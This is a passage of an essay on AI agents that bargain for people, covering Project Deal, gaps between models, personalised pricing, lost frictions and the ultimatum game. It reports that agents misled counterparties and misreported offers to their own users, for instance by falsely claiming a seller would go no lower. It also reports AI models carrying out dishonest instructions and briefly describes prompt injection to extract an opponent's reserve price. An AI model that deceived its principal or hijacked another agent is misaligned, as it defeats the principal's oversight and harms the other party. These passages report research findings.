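However, before ranking the four markets, the participants saw what their delegates had bought and sold in each one. An ordinary user with a single delegate would see only one result. If the ruby's owner had been willing to take $30, a sale at $35 would have looked like a success, and the owner could not have learned from it that another delegate could get $65.

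Anthropic warns that people on the losing end of such gaps might not realise they are worse off. Firms are much more likely to realise it, because they make enough sales to measure the difference. Anthropic needed 782 transactions across the four markets to estimate price effects of two or three dollars, far more than any participant made. A shop that makes 10,000 sales can use one model with half its customers and another with the rest, then compare the average prices. It has good reason to do so, since a model that loses $2.45 a sale would lose $24,500 over 10,000 sales. A household that makes a single sale through the same model loses only $2.45 and has no other sales to compare it with.

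Competition among suppliers of delegates may therefore serve firms better than households, because people can't reward a better delegate if they can't recognise one. A consumer organisation could help by comparing delegates and publishing the results, as some already do for washing machines. People would have little ground to complain about the deals themselves, since they still gain from the trade and Ferguson's list of things that invalidate consent doesn't include ignorance of what a better delegate would have won.

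### Is it the model or the instructions?

An earlier experiment found a smaller penalty for weak delegates. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents bargain over consumer goods. Buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2 per cent more than if the agents had been equally capable, according to *The art of the automated negotiation*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

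On a $1,000 phone, 2% is $20. In Project Deal, a buyer with Haiku lost about a fifth of the median price. One plausible reason is that a new phone has a well-known retail price, while the value of a broken bike is hard to judge. If so, skill should matter more in agreements with no obvious going rate, such as lawsuit settlements or contracts for specialised work.

Weak delegates also made the more basic mistake of overspending. In one example from Stanford HAI, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that typically cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. If $500 was the most the buyer could afford, no deal would have been better. Bargaining theory assumes that neither side will accept less than its disagreement point, which is what it would get without a deal, so an agent that ignores its principal's budget can leave the principal worse off than any split of the surplus would.

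Telling a delegate to bargain hard brought little benefit in Project Deal. Delegates with such instructions were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and they didn't pay less as buyers. Their items sold for about $6 more, but their principals had also named asking prices about $26 higher in the interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. The delegates could follow instructions about manner. One negotiated throughout as an exasperated cowboy down on his luck because its principal had asked it to.

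Participants chose their own instructions, so the comparison between instructions is less reliable than the one between models. Anthropic addressed this problem in *Project Swap* (2026), a book exchange across six offices. Each employee brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent a delegate to trade with the others. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

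The delegates' limited knowledge of their principals mattered more to the market's overall success than either of these. Each participant ranked ten books, and the delegate's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61 per cent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so a typical delegate got about 27 right, while guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, which seems fair. Still, the market fell short mainly because the delegates knew too little about people, not because they traded badly. A stronger model can't bargain for something it doesn't know its principal wants. Someone whose delegate has worked for them for years might do better than a new user with the same model.

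A contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives more reason to think that instructions matter. Participants wrote and refined prompts, the instructions that tell a model how to act, for agents that then faced one another in more than 180,000 negotiations (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). Warm agents had better outcomes, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms when they reached a deal, but they were more likely to reach no deal.

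These results can be reconciled with Project Deal's. The people in the MIT contest were trying to write a winning prompt, while Anthropic's employees were mostly stating a preference in a short interview. Together, the results suggest that good instructions help but that obvious ones, such as "bargain hard," don't.

Having an agent reason step by step before replying also worked well in the contest. So did prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the other side's model mistakes for an instruction. This is closer to hacking than to bargaining. If a seller's delegate tricked the buyer's into revealing that its principal would pay up to $16, it could ask for $15.99 and take nearly the whole surplus. A firm with a security team is better placed than a tenant to protect its delegate from such tricks.

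Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, found that when AI agents bargained, outcomes still depended heavily on who had written their instructions. Outcomes were, if anything, more dispersed than in bargains between humans. Anthropic acknowledges that its own finding is somewhat in tension with these results.

If Imas and colleagues are right, giving everyone the same model would not make representation equal, because people who are good at explaining to a machine what they want would still do better. This gap might be cheaper to close than the gap between models, since a good prompt can be copied for free. A tenants' association could write one for all its members. But the association couldn't as easily supply the details each member would need to add, such as how much they would give up for a second bedroom.

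### Evidence that better models needn't take more

Kulveit's argument holds only if spending more buys a more capable delegate and a more capable delegate wins better terms. A supply-chain experiment from August 2026 casts doubt on the second condition. The more capable model reached more balanced splits between buyer and supplier, and a weaker model earned its buyer more.

This has at least two possible explanations. The stronger model may have given weight to fairness when its principal hadn't asked it to, in which case it was not fully loyal and its principal had a reason to replace it. Or it may have judged that a supplier with a decent margin would be more dependable, which could serve the buyer well over several years but would look like weakness in a test that counted only the first contract. Either way, a model's score on general ability tests is an imperfect guide to how much it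 will take from the other side.

The finding weakens the claim that the richest party's delegate will always win, but weaker parties would be taking a risk if they relied on it. A large buyer that makes thousands of purchases can find out which model earns it the most and use that one, even if it is less capable.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) gives a more hopeful result. In this experiment, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, with some form of AI help. Delegates that could act for a player benefited other players, even those who didn't use one themselves. A delegate can do this by proposing mutually beneficial trades that the people would have missed. If a delegate raises the total from 100 to 130 and takes 70, the other side gets 60 instead of the 50 it would have had from an equal split of the original total.

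This is a valid objection to assuming that a more skilled delegate always gains at the other side's expense. It applies best when the parties are negotiating over several things and value them differently. A landlord might care most about a long lease and a tenant about a low rent, and a skilled delegate for either could propose trading one for the other. The objection applies much less to the sale of a ruby, where every extra dollar the seller gets comes from the buyer.

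Even a second-rate delegate could be better than the negotiating help people have now. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, claims in its full title that frontier agents have reached the level of MBA students. It uses business-school cases with fixed payoffs and includes data from 167 human negotiation sessions at an elite business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents. Few tenants have a business-school graduate to help them negotiate rent. If the landlord already has a professional negotiator, giving both sides AI delegates could narrow the gap between them, even if the landlord's delegate is somewhat better.

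The most recent large comparison comes from Yale, which in December 2026 announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The announcement said the analysis would give some of the clearest answers yet about which system gets the better deal and why, but as Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) notes, it named neither the models nor the winner. The size of the winner's margin would matter more than its identity. If the five models divide the gains almost equally, buyers would have little reason to worry about which of them to choose as a delegate, though the results might not apply to the cheap models that many people would use.

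### Unequal stakes, threats and one-sided deals

In Project Deal, everyone had the same budget. Nobody urgently needed a deal, and a person who failed to sell an old bike just kept it. The participants were colleagues who would meet to exchange the goods, and at least one asked Claude to be nice for that reason. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

A larger difference in what the parties stand to lose could make a delegate's skill either more or less important. If a tenant has to leave their current flat this week, a weak delegate might reveal the deadline to the next landlord. But if that landlord already knows about the deadline, has ten other applicants and makes one final offer, even the best delegate may be able to do nothing except accept. An experiment could separate these possibilities by randomly varying both the model and what each person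 would get without a deal, whereas Project Deal varied only the model.

None of the delegates could threaten to harm anyone, either. In Nash's later model, a party gains by credibly committing itself to a threat that would be harmful to carry out. A stronger delegate might be better at making such commitments, spotting a bluff or finding out what the other side fears most. A simple delegate might also do well against threats, because it would keep repeating its principal's last offer and couldn't be frightened into changing it. The ping-pong ball sales provide little evidence either way.

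The experiments also mostly matched one agent with another, so they hardly test Kulveit's worry about companies that run many copies of an agent, which Sharp and colleagues would call a gap in quantity. Project Deal tested only a moderate gap in quality, between two models of the same generation from the same company. Its participants could not reject a deal before their delegates agreed to it.

### Will cheap models catch up?

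Both models in Project Deal are now out of date. *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) lists four generally available Claude models as of November 2026: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. A fifth, Mythos 5.2, is available through verification programmes for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Today's Haiku may well bargain better than Opus 4.5 did, but a tenant who uses it might now face a landlord who uses Fable.

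Whether the difference will still cost the tenant money depends on whether bargaining has a ceiling, a level of skill beyond which a stronger delegate can't get better terms. Noughts and crosses has one, since a cheap phone can play it perfectly and a supercomputer can't do better. Chess is different in practice, because a strong program still beats a weaker one even when both could beat every human.

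Once a delegate is competent, extra skill probably helps little with simple purchases. If a product has a standard price and several sellers, a delegate has to find the sellers, compare the offers and avoid paying too much. Rubinstein's model is an extreme case, in which both sides know everything relevant and reason perfectly, so extra intelligence would make no difference. Extra skill is more useful in negotiating an employment contract with twenty clauses, because each side has to guess what the other cares about, and there may always be a better package that neither has thought of.

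Suppose, as a made-up example, that cheap delegates always stay one year behind the best ones, and that the share of the surplus a principal loses to its delegate's mistakes halves every year. If the best delegate loses 8 per cent this year, the cheap one loses 16, a gap of 8 percentage points. Three years later they lose 1 and 2 per cent, a gap of 1 point. The cheap delegate is still a year behind, but that now makes little difference to its principal.

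Suppose instead that results depend on the difference in skill between the two sides, as in the Elo ratings used for chess. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect about 76 per cent of the available game points, whether the two are beginners or grandmasters. If a one-year delay always amounted to 200 rating points, cheap delegates could improve forever without doing any better against expensive ones.

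An ordinary exam can no longer rank the best models once they all get nearly full marks. *PieArena* tests models through negotiation, which stays hard because their opponents improve too. That is useful in a benchmark, but it is a problem for universal basic agency, because its minimum standard would have to keep rising.

The gap in quality between delegates will probably close in some kinds of bargaining but not in others. It could close for phones and train tickets but stay wide for lawsuits and business contracts, where the stakes are higher and a richer party has more reason to pay for the best delegate. Where it closes, the terms will depend more on what each side could do without a deal. For example, a landlord who can wait another month would still have an advantage over a tenant who needs a home now, even if the tenant had a perfect delegate.

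## Whether cheap bargaining removes protections that friction gave the weak

A tenant who bargains badly still has some protection if the landlord charges everyone in the building the same rent, doesn't know how much this tenant needs the flat, and never checks for banned pets. Economists call such obstacles frictions and usually count them as waste, but weaker parties have partly depended on them. AI delegates could remove that protection by making it easy to learn about people, tailor terms to them and check whether they comply.

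### Ten buyers and one seller

Suppose ten buyers value a good at 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, and it costs nothing to make. If the seller has to charge everyone the same price, no price earns more than 50 does. At that price six people buy and four go without. The seller earns 300, and the six buyers together pay 150 less than the most they would have paid.

Now suppose the seller's software can work out what each buyer would pay and charges exactly that. All ten buy, and the total gain rises from 450 to 550, but the seller takes all of it. The Sling, a site about competition policy, gives the example of a shopper who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs. If charged $2.65, the shopper is no better off than if they had kept the money.

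If the buyers have delegates too, and each delegate wins half of what the good is worth to its principal, the buyers keep 275.

| Price | People who buy | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for everyone | 6 | 300 | 150 |
| Each buyer's full value | 10 | 550 | 0 |
| Half of each buyer's value | 10 | 275 | 275 |
| 60 per cent of each buyer's value | 10 | 330 | 220 |

The result therefore depends on whether both sides get the technology. But the seller earns less from the even split than from a single price, so a seller that can refuse to haggle would post a price instead. It would bargain only if it expected more than about 55 per cent of the value. At 60 per cent, the seller and eight of the ten buyers gain, but the two who value the good most pay more than they would at the single price.

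Whether the new prices help weaker parties depends on why the two buyers value the good so much. If they are rich, they pay more and everyone else pays less, as with a student discount. If they are desperate, like a parent who needs a taxi to the hospital at night, the people with the greatest need pay the most.

The two delegates must also agree on the value before they can split it. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, shows that they can follow the same fairness rule and still fail to trade. Suppose both must leave the buyer half the value. If the seller's agent estimates the value at 100, it asks for 50. If the buyer's agent estimates 80, it will pay no more than 40, and there is no sale. Proof that the seller's agent followed the rule wouldn't help, because the agents disagree about the value, not the rule. A seller with one posted price doesn't need to estimate any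 individual buyer's value.

### Personal prices at ZipRecruiter

Some of the best field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment service that charges businesses a monthly fee. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022), Dubé and Misra randomly varied the price shown to new customers and used the results to estimate how much each business would pay, given what it had said about itself when it registered. They predicted that personal prices would raise profit by 19 per cent compared with the most profitable single price, $327. Customers' total surplus would fall by 25 per cent (23 per cent in their 2017 working paper), although 63 per cent of customers would be charged less than $327.

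A second experiment, on about 5,300 smaller firms, broadly confirmed the predictions about revenue. ZipRecruiter earned $41.59 per prospective customer with personalized prices and $37.79 with a single price of $249, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

As in the last row of the table, most buyers would pay less than the single price and a minority would pay more, but here the minority's losses would outweigh the others' gains. The businesses that got lower prices tended to be small, with part-time staff, so in this market the weaker customers mostly did better. ZipRecruiter's $499 cap on personal prices greatly reduced the estimated loss to customers, to 2 per cent, while profit still rose by more than 8 per cent. Dubé and Misra don't claim that this would hold for other firms.

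The effect on the single price was larger. ZipRecruiter had been charging $99, far less than its customers would pay, and after the first experiment it raised the price to $249. By the working paper's estimates, going from $99 to personal prices would reduce customers' surplus by 47 per cent, and about 31 of those 47 points would come from the move to the best single price. The company's ignorance of its own market had been the customers' main protection, and a ban on personal prices wouldn't restore it.

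ZipRecruiter's case also provides little evidence about competition. *Personalised Pricing* (2025) concludes that finer personalisation generally moves welfare from consumers to suppliers, but suppliers can also lose if it makes them compete harder for price-sensitive customers.

Some lawmakers are trying to restore some of that friction. In November 2026 the New York City Council voted 44–5 to bar businesses from using personal data to charge people different prices for the same product, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, as Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. The bill exempts legitimate loyalty schemes and student discounts. In July New Jersey became the third state to restrict the practice, after Maryland and Connecticut, according to EPIC's *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action*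 (2026). It is less clear how such laws would treat a price that two delegates negotiated after the buyer's delegate had told the seller everything about its principal.

### What a faithful delegate gives away

A delegate can reveal what its principal would pay without mentioning a number. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones on behalf of invented characters, such as a graduate student or a consultant who flies a lot. They wrote each character to suggest a budget between $50 and $500 but gave the agent no figure. A second model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and guessed the most the buyer would pay. The guess rose by about a dollar for every extra dollar in the intended budget.

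Deleting every mention of the buyer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversation barely helped, since the guess still rose by 93 cents per dollar. The information was in how the agent shopped, such as whether it deliberated over a $40 difference. When the agent had only a confidential budget and no description of the buyer, the guess rose by just 21 cents.

The characters were fictional, and their "true" budgets were what Alavi and Nozari thought such people would spend. The second model may therefore have been recognising stereotypes, which would work less well on real shoppers. Still, the result weakens the hope that loyalty will protect buyers, because here the leak came from representing the buyer well. Giving the delegate a number instead of a life story would help, but the delegate might then choose less suitable headphones. The buyer's own agent may also misuse the description,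 in which case it would no longer be a loyal delegate. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) reports that agents with access to personal data can drift away from the user's interest, in a way that resembles personalised pricing, even when instructed to serve it.

### Terms that were too costly to tailor

Giving both sides delegates doesn't always restore the protection. Suppose ten people buy health insurance. Nine will each cost the insurer 100 a year, and the tenth, who is ill, will cost 1,100. If the insurer can't tell them apart, it has to charge each person 200 to break even.

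If each customer now has a loyal delegate that can prove its principal's state of health, the nine healthy customers' delegates will do so, because it cuts their premiums to 100. The tenth customer's delegate can keep quiet, but the insurer will infer that the customer is ill and charge 1,100. The insurer makes no more money than before. The ill customer is worse off because the other customers' delegates disclosed, and a better delegate wouldn't help.

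Krier imagines an insurer that gives a discount to people who let their delegates discourage sugary purchases, and a reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute site suggests that insurers could see people's diet and exercise data. A rule that everyone pays the same premium would protect ill customers, but it would also have to stop healthy customers from volunteering their records.

But uniform terms don't always favour poorer people. Many households pay a flat price for electricity, although it costs more to supply at busy times. *When Do Consumers Lose from Variable Electricity Pricing?* (2025) describes conflicting studies of what happens when the flat price ends. One found that low-income households benefited most, because they use electricity more evenly through the day. Two others found that these households' bills rose, in one case because they used more at peak times and in the other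 because they used little overall. A flat price helps households that cost more to supply than they pay, and these may not be the poorer ones.

### Quiet non-compliance

Weaker parties have also relied on not doing everything they were supposed to do, as the political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985). According to the Center for Ethnography's summary, he claims that peasants turn to foot-dragging and desertion more often than to open revolt.

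Scott's *Everyday Forms Of Resistance* describes Malaysian rice farmers who legally owed a tenth of their harvest as an Islamic tithe. Some never registered their land. Others under-reported their crop or handed over damp grain mixed with straw and stones. On average they delivered less than a fifth of what they owed, and nobody rioted or signed a petition. The farmers thought the tithe unjust, since landlords and businessmen escaped it and none of the grain came back to the village for the poor. Most of them still gave grain privately to poor relatives and neighbours.

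A government that could measure every field from the air and grade every sack would collect all 10. The farmers' delegates could then ask openly for a lower rate, but from a worse disagreement point, because without an agreement the farmers would lose 10 sacks instead of the 2 they lost before.

But the cost of checking was only part of what protected the farmers. Scott thinks the authorities could have collected more by prosecuting thousands of them, but the ruling party needed their votes, and cheap monitoring wouldn't change that. A tenant who quietly ignores a clause in a lease has no vote to withhold from the landlord, so lax enforcement matters more to the tenant.

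### Frictions that shut people out

There is good evidence for the opposing case, that friction mostly hurts the weak. For many poor people, friction means a form to fill in. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality* (Herd and Moynihan 2023) describes the administrative burdens of the American safety net, some of which low-income people find harder to navigate. The US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences describes one state's application process for SNAP, which helps people buy food. Applicants must submit several documents and complete an interview. If they miss either step, the state rejects them for incomplete information, not because they are ineligible.

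NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption* presents an experiment by Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues that made interviews for food assistance more flexible. Participation was about 13 percentage points higher at first, 6 points higher after 30 days and 2.5 points higher after 90. The gap may have narrowed because people who missed out applied again. If so, the old interviews mostly delayed help buying food, though a month is a long time to wait for it.

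Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, is a current example. A new federal rule requires some recipients to work or volunteer 80 hours a month or study at least half-time (PBS News, *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements*, 2026). Nebraska introduced the rule early. Galewitz (2026) reports in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* that people there are losing cover because of the paperwork.

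A delegate that saved payslips and filed them on time could prevent many such losses, and even a cheap one might be enough. It would also reduce repetition in places like Louisiana, where residents have to send similar applications to several agencies, according to *An Assist in Getting Public Assistance* (2026). But a government that wanted fewer claimants could respond to easier applications by requiring more paperwork. Sharp and colleagues also warn that if public services come to expect agents, citizens without one will be at a disadvantage.

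Hidden fees are another friction that delegates could remove. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters, their assistants and six sellers. Each contract included an extra that the renter had to cancel online before a deadline. Renters without an assistant cancelled it in time on 36 per cent of rentals, compared with 97 per cent when an assistant could cancel for them.

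The assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when the sellers couldn't change their terms, and $8.70 when the sellers could adapt and raised their daily rates. Economic theory suggests that sellers will recover lost fees partly from people without assistants, and a simpler model had forecast that this would cost those people $3.60 a day. In the simulation, it cost them about 40 cents, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test is optimistic in one respect, because the simulated renters read the small print on most days and real people hardly ever do. Sellers could also defend themselves effectively by accepting cancellations only by phone, which cut the assisted success rate to 13 per cent.

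### How to tell protection from exclusion

Friction tends to protect the weaker side when it hinders the stronger one, but it tends to exclude the weaker side when that side has to overcome it. For example, not knowing what a buyer would pay is a problem for the seller, while a missed interview is a problem for the applicant.

Court costs protect poor people from some lawsuits and prevent them from bringing others. In the earlier example of the factory, a legal claim cost each household 200, so nobody sued over a loss of 50. The same cost stops a lender from suing over a debt of 50. If delegates cut the cost to 1, 10,000 households could sue the factory and a lender could sue 10,000 borrowers. Whether poor people gained overall would depend on how often they are owed money and how often they owe it, which researchers could estimate from court records.

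A more reliable method is to remove one friction for a randomly chosen group and see what happens to the poorest people in it. The SNAP experiment did roughly this for interviews, and the ZipRecruiter experiments did it for a seller's ignorance. Researchers also have to measure the effects on people who don't use the technology, as Huang and Xiao did by following renters who never got an assistant. If an insurer offered discounts for sharing medical records and nine in ten customers shared them, a survey of only those nine might find them all satisfied but would miss the effect on the customer who didn't share.

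## Whether delegation weakens people's refusal of unfair offers

A landlord may hesitate to offer terrible terms, even to a tenant who would gain by accepting them, because the tenant might take offence and walk away. People often refuse a gain out of anger, whereas the bargainers in Nash's and Rubinstein's models refuse only if they expect a better one later. The other side's fear of an angry refusal gives weaker parties some protection, which a delegate that never takes offence could remove.

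Economists study such refusals with the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. If both cared only about money, the responder would accept 1 out of 100 and the proposer would offer no more than that. But offers typically average 40 to 50 per cent, according to *Individual and Group Behavior in the Ultimatum Game*, and responders refuse many offers that would have left them richer. Experimenters have found the same pattern with different populations and amounts of money. Sutan and Vranceanu, in *Lying about Delegation*, report that responders usually accept nearly all offers close to half and almost none below 20 per cent.

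Low offers can therefore earn proposers less than fairer ones. In a preliminary experiment by Sutan and Vranceanu, proposers could keep either 170 or 120 units out of 200. Responders accepted the remaining 30 only 54 per cent of the time, so trying to keep 170 earned about 92 on average. Keeping 120 would have earned more if at least 77 per cent of responders accepted 80. Proposers still tried to keep 170 in 44 per cent of cases.

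### How the threat of refusal raises an offer

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt (1999) explained such behaviour by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal results. In their model, a party who gets x while the other side gets y has the utility

x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here α measures how much the party minds being behind, and β how much it minds being ahead.

Suppose a responder with an α of 1 gets an offer of 20 out of 100. The proposer would have 60 more, so accepting is worth 20 − 60 = −40 to the responder, and refusing is worth 0. The responder refuses anything below 33⅓. A proposer who cares only about money and knows this will offer 34 instead of 1. (A proposer with a β above 0.5 would offer 50 without any threat, because each unit given away closes the gap by 2.)

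The threat of refusal also protects people who would never carry it out. Suppose half of all responders have an α of 1, the other half care only about money, and the proposer can't tell them apart. Offering 1 earns the proposer 99 half the time, or 49.5 on average. Offering 34 earns 66 every time, so the proposer offers every responder 34.

Suppose a growing share of responders use delegates that accept any gain, and proposers still can't tell who will refuse. Once more than two thirds of responders accept anything, an offer of 1 pays the proposer better than an offer of 34. Proposers then offer everyone 1, including people who bargain for themselves, and those angry enough to refuse get nothing.

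A delegate told only to earn as much as possible might accept a split that gives its principal 1 and the other side 99 in a single deal. That would be disloyal to a principal with an α of 1, who would prefer no deal. But the delegate would have to know this preference, and few people would think to mention it when asking for help with a lease.

### Who gets the blame

Delegation can also change how the stronger side behaves. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) had people repeatedly share money with a recipient, either directly or by hiring an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. A principal who keeps rehiring the agent that brings in the most money can get an unfair split without ever asking for one. Because the recipients could not refuse, the experiment shows that delegation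 reduced generosity, not that it reduced the fear of being refused.

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) gave players who lost out a way to punish the others. In groups of four, the first player could divide 20 points equally, choose an unfair split of 9, 9, 1 and 1, or let the second player decide between the two. One of the players who would get 1 under the unfair split could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points. When they left the choice to the second player, who then chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 on average and the second player lost 3.96.

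When punishment was impossible, 17 per cent of first players delegated, compared with 56 per cent when it was possible. Delegating also had the highest expected payoff, at 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. When the same people played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and the punishers never learned to blame the first player more.

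In another version, the first player could let a die choose the split. If the die landed on the unfair split, the first player lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 for choosing it directly. Delegating to a die therefore reduced the punishment by about 36 per cent, while delegating to a person reduced it by about 69 per cent.

Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people assign responsibility according to how much each player's action raised the chance of the unfair result. A human delegate could have chosen fairly and so takes much of the blame. If a loyal AI delegate simply does what its principal asked, nearly all the responsibility should stay with the principal. But the other side can judge this only if it knows the instructions, and an instruction like "get me the best price you can" sounds innocent.

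Vague instructions of this kind seem to make bad behaviour easier. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which they could gain by cheating. People asked for more cheating when they could set a broad goal than when they had to spell out rules. AI models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The study measured lying about results, which differs from hard bargaining, but people who set a vague goal might not notice their delegate doing either.

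*Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) bears most directly on refusal because it used the ultimatum game. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate made the offer, whether they had to use one or chose to. *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007) gives two possible reasons. Responders may be more willing to accept an offer from a third party, or they may be reluctant to refuse because that would also punish the delegate. The second reason would not apply to software that has no fee to lose.

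Delegates could hurt responders too. When proposers couldn't observe the responder's delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers expected a delegate to be more willing to accept tough offers. A tenant who hires an AI agent might therefore get a worse first offer before the agent has done anything. In a later account of the experiment, Fershtman also describes the responder's delegate as having a strategic advantage, so the effect may depend largely on what the other side can see.

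In Sutan and Vranceanu's main experiment, proposers who had chosen the split themselves could claim that a delegate had chosen it. Responders were more likely to accept poor offers in games that allowed this lie. One in five human delegates refused to serve as a scapegoat. A landlord could blame an algorithm in the same way, and a simple program would be unable to refuse.

### When delegation makes people fairer

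Other experiments found the opposite. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch (2018) found that people playing the ultimatum game through an agent made fairer offers, and were less likely to accept unfair ones, than when they played directly. They argue that programming an agent makes people take a broader view, consider the other side's position and rely on social norms. Asking people to decide in advance could have a similar effect even without an agent.

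This fits Köbis and colleagues' results better than it first seems to. Someone who has to write down what to do with an offer of 10, 20 or 30 must think about which offers are acceptable, while someone who types "get me a good deal" can skip that step. If this difference explains the results, the design of the delegate matters more than delegation itself, and most people will probably prefer a delegate that asks them fewer questions.

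In Fershtman's 2007 experiment, delegates were also kinder. One player could send up to 100 points to another, and the experimenters tripled whatever was sent. When the second player decided how much to return, the sender got back 49 points on average. When a neutral agent on fixed pay decided, the sender got back 112.5. The groups had only 10 and 15 observations, though the difference was statistically significant. But the agent was being generous with the second player's money, which a loyal delegate would not do.

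### People and AI models facing each other

The best recent evidence on how people bargain with AI comes from *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026). At the University of Osaka, 78 people divided 100 points in each of ten rounds, with up to three alternating offers per round. Each refusal cut the value of the first player's points by 40 per cent and the second player's by 60 per cent.

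Theory predicts an opening offer of 16. The first player could demand everything in the last stage, so the second player would have to offer 60 in the middle stage and keep 40, which the delay would make worth only 16. People offered far more than this, though slightly less to an AI model, GPT-5.4, than to another person:

| Other side | People's average opening offer | Offers below 50 that people accepted |
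|---|---|---|
| A person | 41.7 | 85.3% |
| An AI model | 38.2 | 86.0% |
| An AI model whose earnings could go to another participant | 38.3 | 97.6% |

People reported less anger towards the AI, but overall they refused its unequal offers about as often as a person's. In the last five rounds, however, they were more willing to accept unequal offers from the AI than from people.

The last row is the most relevant to delegates, because a delegate's earnings always go to someone. If people hesitate to refuse because a human would lose money, a firm might get more by sending an agent and mentioning whom it works for. However, the person who benefited in the experiment had no part in making the offer, whereas people have more reason to be angry at a landlord who has told a delegate to press for the highest rent. Also, almost all of the AI's offers were exactly 40, so we can infer little from the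 acceptance rates about how people would respond to an offer of 10.

As the responder, GPT-5.4 sometimes refused offers that would have earned it something. In separate tests, it accepted an offer of 24 in 30 per cent of cases, an offer of 30 in 62 per cent and an offer of 38 in 98 per cent. During the experiment it refused 41 offers, and in 40 of those cases it made a counteroffer that, even if accepted, would have earned it less than the offer it had refused. Its prompt gave the rules of the game, its role and the history of the round.

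This is good evidence that AI delegates can have a habit of refusing unfair offers, but it is less clear that the habit would last. The model's explanations for its opening offers were mostly strategic and rarely included fairness. It may have learned to refuse from human examples, or misjudged how much it would lose by waiting. A delegate that calculated better and was firmly instructed to maximise its principal's income might stop refusing.

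Older models conceded too readily in bargaining. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Most colours were worth different amounts to different players, who knew only their own values. They then replayed the games with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. People tended to propose swaps of about one chip for one, even though colours differed in value. The models proposed trades that gained them little, sometimes offering five chips for one, and the other players rarely refused.

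GPT-4o still earned about as much overall as the human players, so a test that compared only earnings would have missed the difference in conduct. A program written only to maximise its expected gain earned the most, even though other players often refused its demands. Hard bargaining can therefore be profitable despite frequent refusals when each player gets several chances to trade, so refusal gives less protection.

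### A principal who stays involved

If delegation weakens refusal by removing people from the bargaining, involving them might restore it. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, using eight models and seven games. Some agents had only a written description of what their user wanted. Others could consult a user, played by another AI model, who gave guidance and had to approve the final deal.

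The side with an active user earned 13.7 per cent more on average, and 25.9 per cent more in a version of the ultimatum game that allowed counteroffers. Users who gave guidance only at the start earned 7.0 per cent more. Passive users, who answered every question with a message such as "I'll leave it to you", gained nothing.

The power to refuse a deal explains little of the gain from having an active user. In a smaller set of runs, an active user raised earnings by 24.0 per cent with the final approval step and by 22.5 per cent without it. The gain came mainly from users telling their agents what to aim for, after which the agents made more offers and conceded in smaller steps.

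Involving users also made the agents behave worse. The share that made false or otherwise improper statements to the other side rose from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent, mostly because of inaccurate claims about the negotiation. Agents misled or wrongly pressured their own users in 14.3 per cent of runs. One agent urged its user to take an offer, claiming that the seller refused to go any lower, when the seller had not said so. None of this misconduct was associated with higher earnings.

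Misreporting is a serious problem for anyone who relies on refusing bad offers at the end. Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper model in Project Deal, misreported something to its user in 46 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.3 per cent. People can't object to an unfair offer if their agent misdescribes it, just as sellers in Project Deal couldn't object to a low price they had no reason to notice. Pan and colleagues simulated the users, so their study can't show how often real people would get angry and say no.

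### Telling a delegate to refuse

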